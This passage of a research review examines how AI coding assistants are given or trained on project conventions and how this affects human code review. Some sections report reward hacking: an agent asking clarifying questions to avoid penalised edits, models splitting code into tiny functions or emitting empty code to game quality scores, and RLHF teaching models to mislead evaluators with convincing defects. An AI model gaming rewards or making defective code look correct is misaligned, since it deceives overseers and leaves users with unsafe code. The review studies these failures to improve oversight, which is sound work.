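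Two teams at the same company could provide the participants. Each team would review changes to its own project and to the other team's project, so that the same people would act as insiders for one codebase and outsiders for the other. This separates knowledge of the project from general skill. The experiment could work as follows:

1. Developers prepare a set of small tasks for each project and write two versions of each solution, one conforming to the project's architecture, naming and decomposition and one not. The versions behave identically, pass the existing tests, come with the same description and are about the same length.
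2. Other members of the team, who will not take part in the reviews, confirm which version fits the project better.
3. The researchers plant a defect in both versions of some tasks and leave the others sound. Some of the defects break a convention, like the missing ownership check, and others follow every convention, like the wrong status.
4. Each participant reviews only one version of each task. Chance determines which version they see and in what order the tasks appear.
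5. The researchers record active review time, whether the participant reports the planted defect, and any objections to correct code. They count requests to follow conventions separately from false alarms.

If familiar structure makes errors stand out, the conforming version should raise $d'$, and more so for insiders than for outsiders. If it makes reviewers complacent, it should raise $c$, again mainly for insiders. If conforming code is simply better written, it should help both groups about equally. The researchers should also compare the two kinds of defect, because familiar structure could help reviewers find broken conventions while making other errors easier to miss.

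Such an experiment would need about 410 reviews of defective changes in each version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between missing 31% of defective changes and missing 40%. That would take roughly 100 insiders if each reviewed four defective changes in each version of their own project's code. This calculation treats all reviews as independent, which they would not quite be, because some reviewers are consistently better than others. Comparing insiders with outsiders, or one kind of defect with another, would require more reviews. The experiment at Microsoft shows that a large company can recruit several hundred engineers for a study of code review, but it might not find enough who know the same few projects.

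If half of the changes in the experiment contain a serious defect, reviewers will soon notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work. This could hide the complacency that the experiment is meant to detect. Adding many correct changes would make the task more realistic, but it would also take each participant longer.

Researchers could reduce this problem by mixing the planted changes into a team's ordinary review queue over several months. The team would have to agree in advance, without knowing which changes were planted, and the researchers would need a reliable way to keep the defects from reaching customers.

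## Giving assistants a project's conventions at writing time

Developers can get an assistant to follow a project's conventions without retraining its model. They can write the conventions as instructions, show the model similar code from the repository, use a tool that extracts the project's norms, or run a checker and send its warnings back to the model. Researchers have measured how well some of these methods work, but nearly always by testing the code rather than observing the people who review it.

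### Instruction files

An instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, sits in the repository, and coding agents load it when they start work. The model then reads the project's rules together with the task. The online shop's file might contain these:

```
- Only files in repositories/ may use `db`.
- Service functions that change an order take `user` and call
  `require_owner(order, user)` right after loading the order.
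- Customers "cancel" an "order". Don't use "void" or "purchase".
```

A model that followed these rules would not write the direct-query version of the cancelling function, and it would include the ownership check that both versions lack. But developers have to notice a convention before they can write it down, and the model can still fail to follow a rule or apply it in the wrong place.

In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 public GitHub repositories in October 2026. The repositories covered 13 programming languages, and all had at least 1,000 stars and recent activity. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder. An estimated 74.4% of the repositories with such files, or only about a fifth of all those checked, had at least one rule on code conventions or quality.

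The 74.4% figure is rough. A language model sorted instructions from 992 repositories by subject, and when Zarzycki sorted 60 statements by hand, the subjects matched the model-assigned ones only 43–50% of the time. Zarzycki also found that 74% of instructions gave no reason. This might make it harder for a model to recognise a justified exception, but nobody has shown that giving reasons changes what agents do.

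### Task success and cost

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help agents solve programming tasks. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which draws on popular Python projects, and built 138 new ones from 12 less-known Python projects that already had instruction files. Each of four agents attempted every task once without an instruction file and once with a model-generated one. On the new tasks, each agent also made a third attempt with the developers' own file. Automated tests checked whether each solution worked.

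The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, while the generated files lowered it by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files clearly increased the cost of running the models, by 20% and 23%. Gloaguen and colleagues say the developers' files raised it by at most 19%, but 19% is the average in their table, and the increase for GPT-5.2 was 42%.

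The files affected how the agents worked. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Agents given the files also ran more tests and read more of the repository's files, which explains some of the extra cost. Overviews of the repository did not help them reach the relevant files sooner.

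This is weak evidence on whether instruction files can convey conventions, because code that ignores the conventions can still pass the tests. The direct-query version of the cancelling function would pass, for example. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that agents can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions, but their experiment tested that use least.

Other findings on agents' efficiency and the files' length conflict. Agents took 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens when a repository had an AGENTS.md file, according to *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla and colleagues, 2026), as cited in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to keep the files short and give concrete commands. But *Toward Instructions-as-Code* (Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) found that projects where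 the merge rate for agents' pull requests had risen had much longer files with more sections, though this could be because well-organised projects write more. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, length made no significant difference.

An agent can also look up conventions as it needs them instead of loading them all at once. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compares loading the whole context file with giving the agent a hint about where to look things up.

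### Which rules agents follow in real commits

Voria and colleagues examined 6,541 commits that agents made in 268 repositories with instruction files. They used a language model to extract rules from the instruction files, keeping only explicit rules that someone could check by looking at the changed files. This excluded rules such as "Run the linter", because running a linter leaves no trace in the code.

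A second model then wrote ten candidate scripts to check each rule, along with ten pairs of made-up commits. In each pair, one commit followed the rule and the other broke it. The researchers kept a script only if it classified at least two pairs correctly and its results largely matched those of another script. This produced scripts for 4,123 of the 6,552 rules. About half of those 4,123 rules never applied to any commit in the data, which left 2,053.

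On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. They always followed 54% of the rules and never followed 37%. This split is partly because the typical rule applied to only three commits, but even among rules that applied to five or more, most were either always or never followed.

| Type of rule | Rules checked | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running the program | 62 | 69.9% |
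| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

Of the differences between types, only the one between implementation details and testing held up in all of the researchers' checks. The low figure for architecture comes from just 40 rules and could be due to chance.

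The scripts are a bigger problem. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of them and found that 27 did not check their rule correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction file as a requirement, which makes a script too strict. If the same share of all 2,053 scripts were faulty, about 590 would be, enough to account for many of the 766 rules that agents seemingly never followed. Other weaknesses could make the instruction files look more effective than they were. Many scripts reported compliance when a commit contained nothing relevant, and agents may have followed some rules by habit without needing the file.

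These results are compatible with Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that agents generally follow instructions. Their clearest evidence concerned named tools, and using a named tool takes less judgement than deciding where a piece of code belongs.

### Retrieving similar code

A tool can show the model examples of a convention instead of describing it. It uses the task, or the code around the place to edit, to search the repository, and adds the most similar passages to the model's input. The model then tends to continue the patterns in them. The RepoCoder system alternates between searching and writing, so its first draft can guide a second search. Many current agents do the searching themselves, with ordinary text search.

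For the order-cancelling task, a search might find this function:

```python
# services/order_service.py
def change_address(order_id, address, user):
    order = order_repository.get_or_404(order_id)
    require_owner(order, user)
    require_status(order, "paid")
    order_repository.set_address(order, address)
    return order
```

This example shows the project's layers, its helper functions, their usual order and the ownership check, without anyone having to write them down as rules. But it doesn't show which lines are conventions. Every function that changes an order needs `require_owner`, while `"paid"` may be right only for some of them. Copying too much can introduce a bug, as when the Netty developer reused an error message without changing the variable. The search could also return a function that has no ownership check because it only reads orders, or old code in a style the team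 has abandoned.

Giving an assistant more examples does not necessarily help. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites research in which retrieved code improved completion compared with using only the current file. However, it also cites a benchmark in which models solved fewer problems as the retrieved text grew longer.

Retrieval seems best suited to conventions about reusing particular functions. Farrag studied review comments that named existing code outside the change under review, such as "Use rootedParentOf util function" on an agent's pull request. Of these comments, 58% named a function, class or other defined item. A large project may have thousands of such items, too many to list in an instruction file. Farrag suggests retrieval could supply them but did not test this.

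### Extracting norms automatically

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, developed RepoNorm, a tool that looks for a project's norms before an agent starts any particular task. It records each norm in four parts:

$$n = (r, s, c, e)$$

Here $r$ is the required behaviour, $s$ the files it covers, $c$ when it applies and $e$ any exception. For the shop, $r$ could be "call `require_owner`", $s$ the service files and $c$ "when the function changes an order". If staff could change any customer's order, that would be $e$.

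RepoNorm acquires norms as follows:

1. It searches contribution guides, documentation and configuration files for stated norms. A language model extracts them, and RepoNorm checks that the source supports both the norm and its scope.
2. It also looks for unwritten norms. A model reads parts of the source code, proposes a pattern and defines which code the pattern should cover. RepoNorm then inspects all of that code or a sample of it.
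3. It weighs the evidence for and against each candidate, consulting the project's history if necessary, and accepts it, rejects it or leaves it for review.
4. It writes the accepted norms to a set of pages arranged by file path, so an agent can look up those for the files it is changing.

The second step works a little like Naturalize, but covers behavior as well as names and formatting. In Jinja, a Python library for generating text from templates, two functions returned a special "undefined" value when given an empty list. RepoNorm initially proposed a norm that every function reducing a list to a single value does this. But `sum` returns zero and `join` returns an empty string, so RepoNorm narrowed the norm to five functions that pick one element from a list. Without this step, an agent might have changed code that was already correct.

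He, Zhang and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects. They prepared a separate list of 160 norms, about 8.5 of which applied to each task, and wrote automated checks for them. Functional tests checked whether the code worked.

One task shows why both are necessary. In Tiktoken, which splits text into tokens, existing code repairs certain malformed characters before encoding them. An agent added a new way to encode text but left out the repair. Its code passed all 18 functional checks but failed the norm check. The omission closely resembles the missing ownership check in the shop.

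The norm compliance rate gives every task equal weight:

$$\text{NCR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\frac{P_i}{P_i + F_i}$$

$P_i$ is the number of norms that the solution to task $i$ follows, $F_i$ is the number it breaks, and $T$ is the set of tasks with at least one norm that the checks could mark as followed or broken. A solution that follows six norms and breaks two contributes 75%.

Three models attempted each task with no extra guidance, with documentation generated by a tool called CodeWiki, and with RepoNorm's pages.

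| Measure | Model | No guidance | CodeWiki | RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution norms (NCR) | DeepSeek | 33.8% | 34.8% | 49.2% |
| | Qwen | 32.2% | 29.3% | 43.4% |
| | Gemini | 25.3% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Behavioural norms (NCR) | DeepSeek | 96.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| | Qwen | 94.8% | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| | Gemini | 87.6% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Tasks passing all functional tests | DeepSeek | 59.5% | 66.9% | 68.6% |
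| | Qwen | 44.6% | 44.6% | 52.1% |
| | Gemini | 30.6% | 37.2% | 36.4% |
| Tasks passing functional tests and all norm checks | DeepSeek | 3.3% | 4.1% | 8.3% |
| | Qwen | 2.5% | 0.8% | 5.0% |
| | Gemini | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

RepoNorm raised compliance with contribution norms by 8 to 15 percentage points. These norms cover tests, documentation, changelogs (lists of changes for users), notes in the code about what changed, style and type annotations. Compliance with behavioural norms, such as Tiktoken's repair, hardly changed, partly because the models already followed most of them. The gains in functional success were not statistically significant. Even with RepoNorm, the best model passed every check on only ten of the 121 tasks.

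Extra text alone probably doesn't explain RepoNorm's gains, because CodeWiki also gave the models extra text about the project but did little to improve compliance. This comparison matters because Zarzycki cites a study in which random rules helped coding agents as much as carefully chosen ones.

However, RepoNorm's accepted norms fully covered only 22% of the 160 on the researchers' list, and 14% of a sample of those accepted norms contained some error. When an automated reviewer admitted more candidates, full coverage rose to 52.5%, but the share with an error rose to about 25%. The models used about 34% more tokens with guidance than without it. All three models were small and inexpensive, so stronger ones might benefit more or less.

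The experiment also hardly tested structural familiarity. Its 11 categories of norms include changelogs and type annotations, but none is specifically about architecture or dividing code into functions. Including a changelog entry may save a reviewer from having to ask for one, but it doesn't make the code itself more familiar.

### Checkers that send warnings back

A checker reads the code and reports violations. An agent can run it after writing a change, read the warnings, edit the code and run it again. Teams can write their own for local conventions. This one looks for the missing ownership check in the shop's service files:

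```python
import ast  # Python's own tools for parsing code

CHANGES_ORDER = {"set_status", "set_address"}

def check_service_file(source):
    for function in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if not isinstance(function, ast.FunctionDef):
            continue
        calls = {
            getattr(call.func, "attr", None) or getattr(call.func, "id", None)
            for call in ast.walk(function)
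            if isinstance(call, ast.Call)
        }
        if calls & CHANGES_ORDER and "require_owner" not in calls:
            print(f"{function.name}: call require_owner first")
```

The check would flag the layered version of `cancel`. It would miss the direct-query version, which is in a handler and never calls `set_status`, so the team would also need a check for uses of `db` outside the repositories. It would accept a function that calls `require_owner` too late or with the wrong user, and it would accept the version of `cancel` that checks for the wrong order status.

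Including feedback in the prompt reduced warnings only modestly in Tran and colleagues' experiment at Google. An agent that has to rerun a checker until its code passes might do better.

A reliable checker can also save reviewers work. If the project blocks any change that fails the check, they can stop looking for that violation. An agent may ignore a rule that appears only in an instruction file, so reviewers still have to look for violations of it. Voria and colleagues tentatively suggest moving workflow conventions, such as the format of commit messages, from instruction files into automatic checks. Their own faulty scripts show that a person should examine model-written checks before a team relies on them.

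### What each method can convey

The methods suit different conventions in the shop.

| Convention | Written rule | Retrieved example | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only repositories use `db` | Easy to state | Shows the usual route, but not that others are forbidden | Can flag every direct use elsewhere |
| The operation is called "cancel" | Easy to state | Shows the term if similar code uses it | Can ban "void", but not every synonym |
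| Call `require_owner` after loading an order | Easy to state | Shows the call in context | Can flag missing calls for a known list of functions |
| Business rules belong in services | Easy to state, hard to apply | Shows where similar rules are | Can't reliably recognise a business rule |
| Reuse an existing helper where one fits | Can't list every helper | Shows a suitable one if the search finds it | Might flag near-duplicates |

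The fourth convention, "Business rules belong in services," shows why architecture is difficult. Someone still has to decide whether a 30-day limit on cancellations is a business rule or part of checking the request. If the shop later adds refunds, a developer has to decide whether they belong with orders or payments, and the existing conventions may not settle it.

Instruction files reflect this difficulty. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of 2,303 files, found that 67.7% covered architecture, according to Voria and colleagues. But only 152 (1.7%) of the 8,726 explicit rules that Voria and colleagues found an agent could act on concerned architecture. Developers apparently describe the architecture much more often than they tell agents what to do about it.

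Architecture rules that developers stated explicitly were not unusually hard to check. The researchers obtained scripts for 72.5% of the architecture rules that seemed checkable, compared with 62.9% of seemingly checkable rules of all kinds. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to be in turning a design into rules. Scripts can check whether each layer uses only the layers it is allowed to, but this covers only part of what an experienced reviewer means by code being in the right place.

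### Effects on reviewers

No published study appears to have compared reviewers' active time or detection rate with and without any of these methods. Gloaguen and colleagues measured whether tests passed, and the other two main studies measured whether code followed rules. RepoNorm's gains might well save a round of review when an agent would otherwise have omitted tests, but its experiment involved no reviewers.

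Farrag came closest, by analysing 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories. In 6.5% of these comments, the reviewer named existing code outside the change. The automatic method missed many such comments and wrongly counted some others, and correcting for both gives roughly 9%. In a sample checked mostly by language models, reviewers used about two-thirds of the genuine references on agents' pull requests to tell the contributor to look at, reuse, follow or update the named code. Reviewers therefore spend some effort supplying project knowledge that the change didn't reflect.

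These comments were more common in larger repositories, and Farrag tested whether the increase was smaller when the repository had an instruction file for the agent. The increase was not clearly smaller or larger with a file (the ratio between the two increases was 1.04, 95% interval 0.78 to 1.39). This doesn't show whether instruction files reduce such comments overall, and projects that write them may differ from others in many ways. Farrag recommends comparing the same repositories before and after they add a file. That could show whether reviewers stop pointing agents to the same helpers, but not whether reviewers work faster or miss fewer errors.

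## Training assistants to produce code in a given style

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Instruction files and retrieved examples leave the weights unchanged, so the model has to pick up a project's conventions again for every task. Developers of assistants can train a model on an organisation's existing code, reward it for matching changes that people made, or reward it when users and reviewers respond well. None of these methods directly measures whether a reviewer can find errors in the model's code.

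### Imitating one organisation or developer

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. If $x$ is the surrounding code and $y$ is what a developer wrote there, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $D$ for the examples. This is the same as minimising the total surprisal of the organisation's code, so its usual names and calls become the model's most probable output. Researchers therefore need a different model to score how familiar the fine-tuned model's code is, because its own score would be biased in its favour.

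*Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2025) tests personalized code completion on the code of 136 Java developers, 100 from the Apache projects and 36 from Spring. A model had to fill in the hidden last 3 to 50 tokens of lines that a developer had added to a method. The test used each developer's 500 most recent examples and counted only exact matches as correct.

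One study started with a small general model of 60 million parameters. For each developer, it fine-tuned one copy on that developer's earlier code (1,000 to 46,600 examples) and another on code from the whole organisation (about 18,000 to 908,000 examples).

| Fine-tuned on | Organisation | Developers whose results improved | Average gain where they improved | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own code | Apache | 76% | 5.4 points | 2.0 points |
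| Developer's own code | Spring | 83% | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Organisation's code | Apache | 93% | 7.8 points | 4.0 points |
| Organisation's code | Spring | 97% | 2.8 points | 2.4 points |

A few developers who had written a lot of repetitive, project-specific code had very large gains, which raised the Apache averages. One developer's project always fetched a certain kind of value by calling `readProperty`. The model fine-tuned on that developer's code produced this call, while the general model produced something else.

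Fine-tuning on the organisation's code worked better than fine-tuning on the developer's own code mainly because there was more of it. When Giagnorio and colleagues cut the organisation's code to the size of the developer's own dataset, all five statistically significant differences among 20 developers favoured the developer's own code. The source of the code also mattered, since the organisation's code did significantly better than the same amount of unrelated code for 12 of the 20. Fine-tuning on the organisation's code also significantly improved the results of Code Llama, a 7-billion-parameter model, for 11 of 20 developers, even though the model had probably already been trained on these projects.

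Exact matching rejects a working completion that uses a different name, which makes it a harsh test of correctness but more relevant to whether code follows conventions. It provides little evidence about architecture or decomposition, because the method already existed and the hidden part was typically only 8 to 10 tokens long. The models were also learning to predict the author's code, which may not be what a reviewer expects.

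Training a separate model for every developer is expensive. An earlier system, *MPCODER* (2024), avoided this by sharing one model of about 7 billion parameters among many users and adding about 20,000 parameters for each, so a thousand users would add only about 0.3% to the model's size. It combined 25 explicit style attributes with features learned from each user's code. On an automatic similarity score, its Java code matched users' styles better than code from the alternatives it was compared with.

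In the online shop, fine-tuning would probably make the model more likely to call `require_owner` if most existing service functions do. If many older functions lack the check, the model would learn to leave it out, because the training objective treats a common mistake the same way as a convention.

### Rewarding similarity to a human's change

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn a high reward more likely. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used records of bug fixes from GitHub, drawn from about 11 million pull requests. The model received a description of the problem and the full text of the relevant files, and its reward was

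$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the answer has the wrong format,} \\ \text{similarity}(\text{model's patch}, \text{merged patch}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

`SequenceMatcher`, a standard Python tool, calculates the similarity without running the code. It finds matching stretches in two sequences and returns $2M/T$, where $M$ is the number of matching elements and $T$ is the combined length of the sequences. The result ranges from 0 to 1.

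Suppose the shop's developers had merged this version of the cancelling function:

```python
def cancel(order_id, user):
    order = order_repository.get_or_404(order_id)
    require_owner(order, user)
    require_status(order, "paid")
    order_repository.set_status(order, "cancelled")
    return order
```

SWE-RL makes several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With four attempts, and counting whole lines to keep the arithmetic simple, the result would be:

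| Attempt | Correct? | Lines | Lines in common | Similarity | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the merged version | Yes | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | +0.31 |
| Same, but without `require_owner` | No | 5 | 5 | 0.91 | +0.22 |
| Same, but checks for `"shipped"` | No | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | +0.15 |
| Direct query, with an ownership check | Yes | 11 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.69 |

Training would reinforce both defective versions and discourage a correct one for having a different structure. Comparing characters instead of lines would give the direct-query version some credit, but its greater length alone would keep its score below 0.7. The version without the ownership check would score about 0.92.

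The reward is still useful on average, because a patch that resembles the right answer is more likely to work than one that doesn't. Wei and colleagues' model, based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, solved 41.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are graded by automated tests. Maintainers had also accepted the merged patches, so these should mostly follow their projects' conventions. But the training covered a huge number of projects, so at best it could teach the model to fit in with the files it is given, rather than any one project's rules.

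The later paper *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that textual similarity was an unreliable reward when it was below 0.5, and that a language model's judgement of whether two patches mean the same thing worked better. Such a judgement should be fairer to the direct-query version, but it would also reward the model less for adopting the project's structure, because it depends more on what the code does than on how it is written.

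*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compared rewards across four models. Rewarding similarity often improved results on one benchmark and worsened them on another. Most of the best results came from rewards based on running the code or checking it statically. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the reward on running the code wherever possible and using similarity only as a supplement.

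### Rewarding what people accept

People's reactions can reflect conventions that nobody has written down. Cursor, an AI code editor, has trained on them at a large scale. Its Tab model suggests a developer's next edit, which the developer can accept with a key press. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

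$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The reward in actual use was more complicated. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, its coding agent. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor was also exploring versions for particular organisations, whose coding patterns may differ from the usual ones.

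The model also learned to earn reward without writing better code. At one point, it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The team noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. They also mention that models can learn to split code into artificially small functions to score well on a complexity measure, which would make the decomposition worse for a reviewer.

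Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each such trick works like a bug report. This is reasonable for problems that users notice, but Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A missing ownership check could stay in the codebase for months before anyone exploited it.

Acceptance is a risky reward because reviewers accept both correct code and code that convinces them it is correct. Let $q$ be the share of changes that are correct, $a_c$ the chance that a reviewer accepts a correct change, and $a_d$ the chance that they accept a defective one. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, the average reward is

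$$q\,a_c + (1-q)\,a_d.$$

These invented values show two ways to increase it:

| | $q$ | $a_c$ | $a_d$ | Average reward | Defective changes accepted, out of 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 6 |
| More changes are correct | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 3 |
| Defects are more convincing | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 12 |

The reward is the same in the last two rows, although one kind of training halves the number of accepted defects and the other doubles it. If familiar structure makes reviewers more willing to accept any code (a higher $c$), training on acceptance would encourage that structure even where it hides defects. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that the rate at which time-limited evaluators accepted incorrect programs rose by 18.3% after a standard form of training on human preferences.

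Other reviewer reactions have related weaknesses. Rewarding a model for drawing few comments also rewards it when nobody reads the code, and a preference rating may reflect how the code looks at first glance. A reviewer's edits are probably the best signal for teaching conventions, though they only cover problems the reviewer noticed. For example, if a reviewer moves a query from a handler into a repository without changing what the code does, the two versions show fairly clearly which structure is preferred in the project.

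AI companies say they train for style. OpenAI (2025) said it had used reinforcement learning to make codex-1, the model behind its first Codex agent, write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences". It later said GPT-5-Codex followed AGENTS.md files better and needed fewer instructions about style. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists a reward for deleting temporary scripts and logs after a task, which would give reviewers fewer irrelevant files to read. These statements show what developers aim for, but are not evidence that reviewers work faster or find more errors.

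### Training for checkability

Another approach is to reward a model for solutions whose correctness is easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this with grade-school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, judges whether they are correct. Training proceeds in rounds:

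1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover then practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same errors are less likely to fool it again.

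The sneaky prover keeps the game from rewarding persuasion alone, because the verifier learns from the errors it missed. With each round, the sneaky prover generally needed more training to find errors that got past the verifier.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) then tested whether the solutions were also easier for people to check. In the test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds per solution and made 15,983 judgements in total. Training a model only to get correct answers made its solutions hard to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. After the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's.

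Training with the game improved accuracy on the problems only about half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a "legibility tax".

They also tried a stricter reward, which gave the helpful prover credit for convincing the verifier only if the answer was correct. This worked less well. The helpful and sneaky provers developed styles so distinct that a tiny model could tell them apart from surface features, and the researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of the errors. The same could happen with code. If helpful solutions always followed a project's conventions and sneaky ones didn't, the verifier might learn to treat conventional code as correct, which is the mistake we want a reviewer to avoid.

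The experiment used one set of fairly easy problems, all with known answers. A pull request takes more than 45 seconds to review, and tests seldom cover everything it must do to be correct. In the shop, if the tests didn't cover ownership, the version without `require_owner` would count as correct, and the game would train the helpful prover to make it convincing.

A successor, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), uses one model to solve the problem and trains a second "translator" model to rewrite the solution, without changing its answer, so that it is easy to check. This improved legibility without reducing accuracy in experiments that were also on mathematics, but the paper leaves studies with people to future work.

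The same division of work could suit code. One model would write a working change, another would rewrite it to follow the project's structure, and tests would check that the two versions behave alike. But a faithful rewrite of the direct-query version would still lack an ownership check, and it would look much more familiar.

The closest successors for code replace the human reader with a formal verifier, a program that proves whether code meets a precise specification. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) trains models this way on a subset of the language Rust. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) adds an audit of the submitted code that can overrule the verifier. A formal verifier would catch the missing check if the specification allowed only an order's owner to cancel it. However, these methods aren't designed to make code easier for people to review, and no published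 experiment appears to have tested checkability training on code with human reviewers.

### Combining style with correctness

A developer who wants code that both works and follows conventions has to decide how to combine the two. The simplest way is to add them up. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) used the reward

$$R = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{quality}},$$

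where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of tests passed and $r_{\text{quality}}$ comes from an automatic analyser. With these weights, a perfectly tidy program that fails every test scores 0.7, while a program that passes them all but has a quality score of 0.3 scores 0.65. Rewarding quality alone is worse still. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, describes a model that learned to produce empty code or nothing but comments, because these maximised its quality score.

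Alternatively, style can count only among solutions that work. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, did this at Xiaomi, a Chinese technology company. Their system, GAGAR, collects 16 attempts at each task and runs the tests. A second agent then inspects the repository and ranks the attempts that passed, using five criteria, one of which is consistency with the codebase's conventions. Each passing attempt $i$ gets a factor $f_i$ between 0 and 1, and its credit in training is

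$$A_i = (1-\bar{R})\,\frac{f_i}{\bar{f}}.$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the share of attempts that passed and $\bar{f}$ is the average factor among them. Every failed attempt gets $-\bar{R}$, however well written it is. Dividing by $\bar{f}$ keeps the total credit for passing attempts the same. When the researchers reduced the credit for weaker solutions without redistributing it, training became unstable.

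To compare the two designs, suppose the assistant makes four attempts at the cancelling task. The original tests check that the function rejects a missing order, cancels a paid one and refuses to cancel a shipped one. A fourth test, which the team may or may not have written, checks that a customer can't cancel someone else's order. The conformity scores are invented and stand in for both $r_{\text{quality}}$ and $f_i$.

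| Attempt | Conformity | Added-up reward, three tests | Added-up reward, four tests | GAGAR credit, three tests | GAGAR credit, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered, with ownership check | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.34 | +0.77 |
| Layered, without ownership check | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.88 | +0.31 | −0.50 |
| Direct query, with ownership check | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.65 | +0.10 | +0.23 |
| Layered, with ownership check but wrong status | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.75 | −0.50 |

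When the rewards are added up, the layered version without the ownership check scores higher than the safe direct-query version, even if a test catches the omission, because the reward for its style makes up for the failed test. Under GAGAR's rule, training discourages the unsafe version if there is an ownership test, but otherwise gives it three times as much credit as the safe but unconventional one.

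GAGAR's grading agent could detect the missing check by comparing the function with its neighbours, and lower the solution's factor. But the factor is always above zero, so a solution that passes the tests still gets positive credit. To discourage the omission, the team would have to make the check a requirement for passing, either by adding a test or by automatically looking for `require_owner`.

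In experiments that trained only on code, Dong and colleagues found that GAGAR raised pass rates on a benchmark of long programming tasks in the later stages of training, and the agent took fewer steps on two benchmarks. Conventions were only one of the five criteria, so these gains don't show how much conformity to them contributed. The aim was to reduce review and revision work, but pass rates and step counts don't measure that work. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no well-documented study that had used a model of readability as a training reward and then measured the result independently.

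A third design leaves style out of training. The assistant writes several candidates, discards those that fail the tests, and submits the one that best fits the project. In the example, it would choose the layered version with the ownership check. If that candidate were missing, it would submit the layered version without the check if there were three tests, and the direct-query version if there were four. Selection can't add a check that no candidate contains, and generating more candidates increases the chance that one looks conventional but has a defect the tests miss.

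Writing several candidates also takes extra computation on every task, whereas the computation used for training is spread over all later tasks. But a team can change its conventions, or use a different score for each reviewer, without retraining the model, because the style preference stays outside it.

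## Whether assistants should match their overseer's conventions

An assistant's overseer is the person responsible for checking and accepting its work. The case for training assistants to match that person's conventions depends on four claims:

1. Human attention limits how much AI-written code a team can safely use.
2. Familiar structure reduces the attention that each change needs.
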